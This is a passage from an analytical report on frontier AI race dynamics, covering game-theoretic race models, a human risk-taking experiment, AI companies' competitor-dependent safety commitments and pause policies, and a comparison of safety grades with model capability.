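| Only their own capability | 81% | 87% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

In this example and in the model generally, teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because they then lack two reasons to cut precautions. A team that knows it is weak will cut them in the hope that the others are weak too, and a team that sees a rival close behind will cut them to stay ahead.

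It can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability, rather than only their own, when enmity is low and cutting precautions gives a large advantage, as in the table, but not when enmity is at its maximum. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. The winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks.

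AI companies can easily compare their released models because test scores are public, but they know less about one another's unreleased models. Their situation is therefore somewhere between the last two rows.

### How much depends on the prize

The model also shows why some followers are less dangerous than others. A company that expects to do well in second place, as Microsoft did when it planned to stay three to six months behind, has a low e. If every firm had an e of 0.1, a gap of 0.1 would be enough for complete safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, similarly argue that if being first brings little advantage, AI companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

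Bova and colleagues suggest that firms reduce enmity (e) by agreeing to a "windfall clause", a promise to give a share of any extremely large AI profits to good causes. This makes losing less bad compared with winning. If firms pledge half of the prize and regard a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, the same as a rival's success, then enmity of 0.4 has the same effect as enmity of 0.25 would without the clause. With a gap of 0.1, the winner's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 60%. The proposal requires firms to trust one another to pay, and payment is hardest to ensure once one of them has won.

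The race model fits many real decisions poorly because of two assumptions. It assumes that the race ends, while AI companies may compete indefinitely. Askell and colleagues argue that firms in an endless race still have a reason to hurry when they are close together, and that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team. A real company may pay for only part of the harm it causes, which would give it less reason to be careful than the model implies.

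*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the risk of disaster as depending on how far the most capable firm has gone beyond a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. In this model, a firm that is behind adds no risk until it takes the lead, however fast it develops. In one of the model's equilibria, the firm behind always develops at full speed, partly because slowing down would give the leader less reason to wait for it.

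That may be reasonable for accidents that only a frontier model could cause, but it leaves out the misuse of weaker models. For example, GLM-5.3 could build attacks on Firefox when it was well behind the leader. Other models of the race focus on the leader. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), for instance, estimates how much competition speeds up development.

### An experiment with human players

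Fernández Domingos and Han tested whether people take more risks when they fall behind in a race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. The instructions described a race for "technological supremacy" and did not mention AI.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. The payoffs for each round, in the experiment's currency, were:

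| Player's choice | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Winners who had chosen Unsafe could lose all their earnings from the race. The researchers set a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90% for each pair and multiplied it by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% chance of losing their earnings. Players who tied faced the same kind of risk, but losers faced none.

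The researchers recruited 471 people, and 340 completed the experiment. The main regressions estimate how each factor relates to the chance of an Unsafe choice, holding the others fixed. They cover 338 players and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The researchers also expected players' general attitude to risk, measured by a separate choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not.

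The researchers added the 10% group after early results differed from their model's predictions. These players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than players in the other two groups. But the three groups played at different times and differed in makeup. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 43% of the 90% group and 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that adjust for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups are no longer significant.

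### Did falling behind make players less safe?

The claim in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their predictions failed. Researchers can usually analyse the same data in many ways, and some will produce a significant result by chance. An exploratory finding is therefore more a reason to run another experiment than a conclusion.

The evidence for this is also thin. In the most detailed regression, being one step further ahead is associated with 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). That p-value is just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers leave out the player's first-round choice, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). In the type of regression they had registered in advance, the p-value for position is 0.064.

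Even the significant result applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients in the same regression gives a different association for each combination of previous choices:

| Previous choices | Coefficient for one step further ahead | Odds of choosing Unsafe multiplied by |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 0.74 |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | −0.078 | 0.92 |
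| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | +0.170 | 1.19 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 1.23 |

After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were further ahead were more likely to choose it again, the opposite of what the title suggests. This was the more common situation, since players chose Unsafe more than half the time. A simpler regression that does not separate these cases also gives a small positive coefficient for being ahead (0.106 or 0.065, depending on whether it includes the first-round choice), but neither value is significant at the usual threshold.

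The rules of the game make these numbers hard to interpret. A player can only get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent, so the leader has always taken more risks so far. People who like the Unsafe option will tend to be ahead and to choose it again, which could hide a real tendency to take risks after falling behind. A better test would give a randomly chosen player in each pair a head start, so that position did not depend on earlier choices.

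Because only winners can lose their earnings, a player who is too far behind to win can choose Unsafe, collect the higher payoff and face no penalty. Some trailing players may have taken more risks for this reason, rather than out of the "fear of falling behind" that the researchers suggest.

At the highest level of risk, a player can even do better by staying behind. Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe, while the other chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on. The second player finishes half a step behind and earns 16.6 units over nine rounds, with no risk of losing them. The winner earns 118.4 units but has a 90% chance of losing them, so its expected earnings are 11.8. Real followers sometimes benefit in a similar way when a leader bears the cost of being first, but a follower that releases an unsafe product can still be sued for the harm it causes.

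### The opponent's last move

The opponent's previous choice predicts a player's behaviour better than position does. In the most detailed regression, its coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which means that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 times as high after only the opponent had chosen Unsafe as after both players had chosen Safe. The opponent's previous choice is significant in all the main regressions that include it.

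The evidence of imitation is weaker in the registered type of regression, which allows for some pairs being generally more inclined than others to choose Unsafe. The coefficient falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057), so some of the apparent imitation may reflect differences between pairs. Even the most detailed of the main regressions leaves most of the variation in players' choices unexplained.

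Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reanalysed the data with a different method, which divides a statistical model's predictions among the factors that produced them. The opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the total. They also sorted players into four types by their pattern of choices, and only 5.6% fitted the type they called "reciprocal catch-up". This suggests that most players were not trying to catch up, although the sorting was rough and the check was not independent, because both researchers who ran the original experiment were on the team.

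Pham and colleagues also had AI models play the game, and the effect of position varied by model. In races with three to five players, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50%) than when it was leading (63%). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time wherever it was in the race.

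These results are weak evidence of how companies behave. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the game. Its answers were correct 97% of the time when it had to recall the rules, but only 22% of the time when it had to work out how a move would change the race. A model can therefore make plausible choices without keeping track of who is winning.

### What laboratory players can show about firms

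In a laboratory experiment, players seemed to pay more attention to what their opponent had just done than to whether their own maximum risk was 60% or 90%. If companies behave the same way, one firm's decision to skip a safety test could encourage its rivals to do the same, whoever is ahead. Making safety practices visible could then help if most firms were careful, but do harm if most were not.

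The experiment cannot show how large such an effect would be in the AI industry. Its players were individuals competing for £2, with two minutes for each decision. A company's decision to release a model involves executives, engineers and lawyers, who may disagree, and some may lose their jobs if the release goes wrong. Players also knew their opponent's exact position and last choice, while companies can hide their best models and their safety shortcuts.

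The game also left out many of the options a follower might have in contest theory. Players could not drop out to save money, and they could not try a research path different from their opponent's. An Unsafe choice always brought faster progress and a higher immediate payoff, so it was not a gamble on an uncertain method. The experiment tested whether people give up safety for speed, which is closer to the Armstrong model than to Cabral's.

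Unsafe choices in the experiment also hurt only the player who made them, so the experiment is about danger to the firm itself. When the danger is to other people, a company might behave better because its employees care about harming the public, or worse because it expects others to suffer most of the harm.

A firm that chose to follow probably has little reason to take risks, while one that tried to lead and still believes it can has much more. Readers would therefore need to consider what each company was trying to achieve when interpreting even outside reviewers' grades of its safety practices.

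## How does a close follower change what the leader does?

In the Armstrong model, a leader gives up more safety the closer its nearest rival is. A lead matters for safety because a firm can delay development by up to the length of its lead without losing first place. If the nearest rival is four months behind, the leader can stop development for four months to test its models and improve its safeguards. It could instead continue at half speed, and the rival would take eight months to catch up. Either way, when the rival catches up, the leader is four months behind where it would have been at full speed.

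In practice, leaders have little time for safety work before a rival overtakes them. First place on Epoch AI's index has changed hands every few weeks since 2024, and some safety questions take far longer to answer. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models would not help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial and other work, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the latest rewrite of its safety policy.

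A follower can use up this time without overtaking the leader, or even trying to, if the leader believes that it might.

### Anthropic's promises about its competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes this reasoning explicit. The policy is the company's safety framework, and version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. It covers three scenarios:

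| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
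| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close competitor with weak safety measures. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation, although it writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. The second promise to delay requires every close competitor to be careful, so one careless follower is enough to release Anthropic from it. A secretive follower could have the same effect, because Anthropic might lack the evidence that either promise requires.

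Both promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or those that accompany a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Acceleration counts as dramatic if the pace roughly doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If Anthropic were a year ahead with a less capable model, the appendix would not require it to delay. Some of its other commitments, such as keeping its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, apply whatever competitors do.

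If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals' models are dangerous too, it must publish what it knows about their capabilities and safeguards, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was once stricter, at least on paper. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how its exception for competitors grew. The first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, with an exception for an "extreme emergency". The second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the general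 promise to pause. Anthropic now starts from looser requirements and tightens them if it has a clear lead or its rivals tighten theirs.

### How other developers treat their rivals

OpenAI has a similar exception in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". The provision drew criticism when Fortune (2025) covered it. OpenAI may make such a change only if overall risk does not increase, as The Decoder reported. The company also promised to announce any change and to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

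A follower can affect Anthropic earlier than it can affect OpenAI. Anthropic's promise to delay lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if the rival has released nothing. OpenAI's exception applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, but it can then loosen safeguards that OpenAI already requires, whereas Anthropic's removes only a promise to wait.

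Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under its own 2025 framework, Meta would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome and the company could not reduce the risk. A follower's model is less likely than a leader's to meet that condition, because a rival's model may already make the same outcome possible.

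All four companies therefore allowed themselves to do less if others did less. The clauses differ in what a rival must do before they apply and in how much the company must then disclose.

### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models whatever its rivals did. It explains the change with an argument in four steps:

1. The risk to society depends on what all AI developers do, not on one.
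2. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place, others might continue to train and release models without strong safeguards.
3. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.
4. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

Anthropic concludes that a pause by one developer alone "could result in a world that is less safe". It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

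The risk almost certainly depends on all developers, at least for misuse. For example, a pause by Anthropic would not have stopped GLM-5.3 from building attacks on Firefox. But some disasters may be possible only with the most capable model in existence. A pause by the leader reduces that danger until someone catches up, so the pause does more good when the lead is longer.

Rivals might also keep going if the leader paused. Karnofsky believes some companies close behind the frontier would see a lone pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, although he does not name them. The next firm in line would then set the pace, and it would not necessarily be the least careful one. In late 2026 Anthropic's closest rivals were OpenAI and Google, which also have safety frameworks. The argument against pausing alone is therefore strongest when the nearest follower is careless, and weaker when the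 careless firm is far behind.

Whether a firm needs frontier models for safety research is a separate dispute. Even if all four steps are correct, any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument. If they all make it, none of them pauses, although all might prefer that everyone paused. Anthropic calls this a "collective action problem" and says the best remedy is probably for outside bodies to judge the safety of every relevant developer.

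### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky, who also helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023, defends the rewrite on other grounds. He writes that a voluntary pause was never one of the main aims, and doubts that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. He also argues that the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed certain thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down, which would have harmed the company greatly and, in his view, done little good for anyone else. Staff were therefore under pressure to conclude that models were not that capable, though he does not think they made unreasonable decisions.

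Karnofsky sees a further problem when a company cannot show that its model is safe but also cannot convince others that it is dangerous. If the company paused then, it might seem to be crying wolf. He accepts that a lone pause could sometimes be the best way to raise the alarm, but he does not want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

Critics reply that Anthropic dropped a promise that people had relied on. Some say employees had told them the policy was binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. They argue that a company has not really committed itself if it can rewrite the commitment when keeping it hurts the company. They also point out that Anthropic's leaders stand to gain financially from continuing.

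Karnofsky answers that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what and who relied on it, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund similarly conclude that the exception for competitors made the promise conditional from the start, but that Anthropic gave the impression that it was binding and did not correct that impression.

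They see three options for Anthropic if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and invoke the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they think is best. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

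Anthropic's old promise to pause may have had some value even if the company was unlikely to keep it. If a company had paused and lost its lead, that would have been a credible signal that it took the danger seriously. If a company admits to a high risk in a published report but goes ahead anyway, the report will probably get less attention than a pause would have.

### What one firm's restraint achieves

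In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan models three AI companies that start level. Each puts 5% of its computing power into safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

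Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower firm knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any one of the three firms destroys the future profits of all of them. A firm that finishes sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize.

A firm will accept another month of delay only if this reduces the total hazard, a measure of risk over the whole period, by enough to make up for what it loses. When one rule binds all three, the required reduction is 0.25% a month, which is simply the cost of receiving profits later. A racing firm requires 8.25%:

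3 × 0.25 + 2 × 7.5 × 0.5 = 8.25

The first term is three times the loss from waiting, because a firm bears only a third of the hazard it adds by moving faster. The second term comes from the prize, which makes up half of what the companies are competing for and already have at stake. Each month of head start improves a firm's odds against each of its two rivals by about 7.5%. Most of the pressure to hurry therefore comes from the chance to take the prize from a rival.

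| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One firm almost stops | 0.06% (rivals 35%) | about 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| A common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule without that limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one firm almost stops on its own, risk falls only 27% as much as it would if the same limit bound all three firms. The other two keep adding to the danger, slowing only from 50% to 35%. Most of the benefit comes from the firm's own restraint, since in the model the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals had not reacted. Their reaction is also uncertain, because with a smaller prize they can respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

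These results support part of Anthropic's argument, since a lone pause lowers the risk much less than a common rule does. But the pause still lowers it, from 75% to 57%, whereas Anthropic fears that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. The model does not fully test that fear, because all three firms in it take equal care and none benefits from another's safety research.

The 69-month result also requires far more delay than any current lead would allow. It takes 51 months longer than racing, and capability research almost stops. A leader four months ahead could delay for less than a tenth of that time before its follower caught up.

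More competitors make the race faster. With two evenly matched firms, the period lasts nearly 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, it lasts 18 months and the chance is 75%. With four, it lasts under 15 months and the chance is 81%. A follower that becomes a real contender could therefore increase the danger even if it is as careful as the others.

Extra safety work does not fully offset this pressure. If every firm spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing firms would raise their spending on capability from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. For the same reason, the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, does not slow the race in the model.

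### Why complete sharing would remove the race

Gan also considers what would happen if every firm published all its findings about capability at once. No firm could get ahead, so hurrying would not improve any firm's chance of the prize. Each firm's research would also move every firm forward, so it would have to take into account all the extra hazard its work created. The firms would choose on their own to go as slowly as they would under the common rule.

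This is consistent with the Armstrong model, in which a smaller gap is more dangerous because a team that is just behind can still overtake the leader. With complete and immediate sharing, that team can't overtake, because its rivals get every advance as soon as it does.

Open-weight releases fall well short of this ideal. A developer that publishes a model's weights can keep its methods and its next model private, and it still has a head start in the months before release. Publication also helps foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. A follower that copies the leader after four months shortens the leader's advantage but does not remove the reward for being first.

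Gan's figures describe an assumed scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing firms would spend half their computing power on capability, then set the strength of the contest so that the model produced that share. If the risk at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed speed at any strength of contest.

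The model also can't show how the race changes when a rival is two months behind rather than ten, because all the firms start at the same point. Its most useful result is the comparison between one firm holding back and all of them doing so, though the size of the difference depends on the model's assumptions.

### When a leader would rather wait

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one of the two firms can be ahead. The leader can limit its development to the pace at which the safety threshold rises, but the follower will then catch up. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends partly on what the leader expects the follower to do next.

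In one of their examples, safety advances half as fast as capabilities can, and the leader has a small lead of 0.1 in the model's arbitrary units. These are the values of its future profits, as multiples of its initial rate of profit:

| Leader's choice | The follower slows down once level | The follower never slows down |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep to the pace of safety until the follower is level | 0.370 | 0.340 |
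| Race throughout | 0.345 | 0.345 |

Fudenberg and Koh give the figures for a follower that never slows down, and the other figures follow from their formulas. The leader waits if it expects the follower to join it at the safe pace, and races otherwise. Both firms lose their profits in a disaster, so they can have reason to go at the safe pace even if neither cares about the public.

A bigger lead makes this leader less willing to wait. If it were ahead by 0.3 instead of 0.1, waiting would be worth 0.344 even with a cooperative follower, slightly less than racing. It would lose more by letting the follower catch up, and would have to wait longer before the two could cooperate.

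Anthropic's policy has the opposite pattern, since the company promises to delay when it is well ahead but not when a careless rival is close. The two can be reconciled because Anthropic says it would sacrifice profit for safety, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit. But a large lead is not enough to make a firm careful, because it gives the firm both time to work on safety and a valuable position that it may not want to give up.

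Whether firms race also depends on the level of risk. In this example, firms that start level at the safety threshold can't sustain a permanent slowdown if the rate of disaster beyond the threshold is below 0.5, because both would earn more by racing. Between 0.5 and 1, they might race or go slowly, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, always racing is no longer a stable outcome, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its follower did not. Firms that underestimate the danger may therefore race when both would have preferred to go slowly.

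### Hidden progress and embedded evaluators

An agreement to go slowly is harder to keep if firms can hide their best models. Fudenberg and Koh study this by assuming that a rival sees a new model only when its developer releases it, after a fixed delay. A firm that cheats can build a lead during the delay, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then starts to race.

Suppose the rate of disaster is a constant 0.9 beyond the threshold, with the other values as before. Keeping the agreement is worth 0.400 to each firm. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival finds out at once, 0.382 if the rival finds out after 0.3 units of time, and 0.410 if the rival finds out after a full unit. The agreement therefore fails if the rival takes longer than about 0.6 units to find out.

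Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company and track its unreleased models. They give the example of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Such evaluators could also help Anthropic judge whether it has a significant lead, but only if they reported enough to reveal its rivals' progress. An evaluator who told the public nothing might still improve a company's safety, but would do little to reassure its competitors.

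Transparency has limits even in the model. If the danger is low enough for racing to be worthwhile, no amount of transparency will make the firms slow down. Racing also remains possible whatever the delay, because a firm that expects its rival to race will usually race too. A follower that refuses to admit evaluators can still hide its progress from firms that do admit them.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

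These ideas became a public dispute in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He called for embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

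Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support, and Altman said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg was less convinced, implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

A delay by Meta can prevent misuse of its model, but it can't replace a delay by a leader. Meta is behind the frontier, so its delay doesn't give anyone more time before the frontier advances.

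Critics suspected the leaders' motives. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The opposite worry is that followers would use a pause to catch up. Both can be right, because a slowdown can lengthen or shorten a lead depending on whom it binds. For a follower that is four months behind and would otherwise keep pace, the possibilities are:

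| Rule | What happens to the four-month lag | Who gains commercially |
|---|---|---|
| The leader stops and others continue | It disappears after four months | The follower |
| Nobody may go beyond the leader's current level | It disappears after four months | The follower |
| Every firm develops at half speed | It becomes eight months | The leader |
| Every firm stops where it is | It lasts as long as the rule does | The leader |

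The charge that leaders want to shut out rivals is therefore fair when they support a rule that slows or stops everyone equally, but not when they support a ceiling on the most capable models, because the leader would lose its advantage. Under any of these rules, costly audits or licences could still favour large companies. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, which would reduce that problem if governments did so.

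We can infer little about companies' motives from what they say about a general slowdown. A leader that feared a catastrophe and one that wanted to protect its profits would both rather have a rule that slowed everyone than pause alone. A follower might oppose the same rule because it thought the danger was exaggerated, or because it hoped to overtake the leader. Musk's support for a slowdown is slightly more informative, since his AI company was trying to catch up and an equal slowdown would have made that harder. A company's willingness to accept a rule that would put it at a disadvantage is better evidence of its motives.

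A ceiling is fairer to followers but may be more dangerous once it ends. While it lasts, safety research can progress without the frontier moving. But more firms will be level when it ends, and none will have a lead that would let it delay further. In Gan's model, adding a third competitor level with the other two raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. A ceiling would therefore need to rise gradually, as safety research progressed, rather than disappear on a fixed date.

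## Do safety practices get worse further from the frontier?

A follower's effect on the world depends on both how careful it is and how close it gets to the leader. The best available comparison suggests that the three leading developers take more precautions than the companies behind them. Among the companies behind, the link between a smaller lag and better practice is weak. In 2026, however, models from each of the two companies with the highest safety grades broke into other organisations' systems.

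The comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, then averaged the domain scores.

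The leaders' grades are good only in comparison with other companies' grades. No company scored above a C+, and the best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was a D+. Reviewers also criticised the leaders for weakening their promises to pause.

Tests for chemical and biological risks illustrate the grades. Anthropic had nine biology and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7 for dangerous help, and ran several other tests. Meta found that Muse Spark reached the "high risk" threshold in its safety framework, and added safeguards that it judged would reduce the risk to moderate or lower. xAI published test scores for Grok 4.1 but gave it no risk level. The institute found no such tests for the DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral models it examined, and no details of any for Z.ai's.

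Most of these models were too capable to justify less testing, though a weaker model may need less. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. That model scores 143 on Epoch AI's capability index, and by June 2026 every follower in the institute's report except Mistral had released a model that scored at least 149. The index measures general ability rather than knowledge of biology, but a developer whose model scores that high has good reason to test for that knowledge.

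### How closely do safety and capability go together?

A rank correlation measures how similarly two lists rank the same companies. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table compares the institute's safety scores with Epoch AI's capability scores, as of 1 September 2026, for each company's best public model released by 3 June.

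| Company | Safety score | Safety rank | Capability score | Capability rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 157.7 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 161.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 154.6 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 152.6 | 5 | 1 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | 150.9 | 7 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 6 | 153.6 | 4 | 4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | 152.1 | 6 | 1 |
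| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | 149.2 | 8 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | 142.5 | 9 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 12. For n companies, Spearman's formula multiplies that sum by 6, divides by n(n² − 1), and subtracts the result from 1:

1 − (6 × 12) / (9 × 80) = 0.90

The two orders are therefore very similar, and the result does not depend much on which models or scores are used. The reviewers mostly graded slightly older models, and using those, with the closest available substitute for each of the three that Epoch AI does not list, gives 0.83. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's scores put Meta ahead of Alibaba, and making only that change raises the figure to 0.93.

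But much of the correlation comes from the gap between the three leaders and everyone else. Among the other six companies it falls to 0.71, and with so few companies, about one random ordering in 15 would produce a correlation at least that high. Google's best model was only one point more capable than Alibaba's, yet Google's safety score was more than twice as high. If safety practices worsened steadily with distance from the frontier, the two companies should have had similar safety scores.

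The capability ranks also went out of date quickly. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the number of companies with a model scoring at least 51 on its index had risen from two to six in six weeks. Moonshot was one of the newcomers, and its Kimi K3 entered in third place. The institute did not grade Moonshot, so the comparison omits one of the leaders' closest followers.

### Do the grades measure safety or openness?

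Companies that publish more tend to get higher grades. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and reviewers can give little credit for precautions a company keeps to itself. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It has too little information to assess how well companies protect their model weights from theft, for example, and it can't check most of what they say about themselves.

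The "current harms" domain should be less affected by this problem, because it relies more on models' results in outside safety tests and on harm that has already happened. Anthropic leads with a B-, OpenAI and Google each have a C, and Z.ai and Alibaba each have a C-, well ahead of Meta's D-. The rank correlation between these grades and capability is still about 0.82 across all nine companies, but only about 0.48 among the six that trail. The leaders' advantage therefore seems real, while the differences among followers may come more from what they disclose.

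Whether a company answered a survey from the institute could also affect its score. The five companies that answered had the five highest scores, and answering is itself one of the indicators. Meta and Google also used the survey to give details of their whistleblowing policies, which reviewers would otherwise have known less about. But Z.ai answered and Alibaba did not, and their scores differ by only 0.01. Companies with good practices may simply be more willing to describe them.

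### Money, law and belief

Something other than capability may make the leaders more careful. Revenue could be the reason, since outside testing and large expert trials are expensive, but companies with more revenue didn't always get higher scores. Alibaba is a far bigger business than Z.ai but scored no better, and Meta earns much more than Anthropic but scored half as high. xAI doesn't seem short of money either, since its parent company, SpaceX, could afford to buy Cursor.

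National regulation explains some of the pattern. All three Chinese companies scored below 0.9, and none has published a safety framework. Chinese law requires developers to register algorithms, label AI-generated content and assess security before launch, but no binding national rule specifically addresses the dangers of frontier models. Chinese companies may also do unpublished safety work for their regulator. The institute gave reviewers a guide to the Chinese rules to make the comparison fairer.

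However, regulation can't explain the differences within a country. The five American companies' scores range from 2.66 to 0.65, and the rank correlation among them is also 0.90. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the world's strictest AI laws.

Founders' beliefs are harder to rule out as an explanation. The founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind took the prospect of very powerful AI seriously before most of the industry did. This could explain both why they reached the frontier early and why they prepared for AI's dangers. If so, a follower would not become more careful just by catching up. By contrast, reviewers found that Mistral's leadership consistently plays down the risks of frontier AI.

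Elon Musk is a difficult case for this theory, because his example suggests that a founder's concern about AI isn't enough to ensure good safety practices. He co-founded OpenAI, has warned about AI for years, and personally supported SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety. But reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company xAI, and noted a gap between what Musk says and what the company does.

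### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

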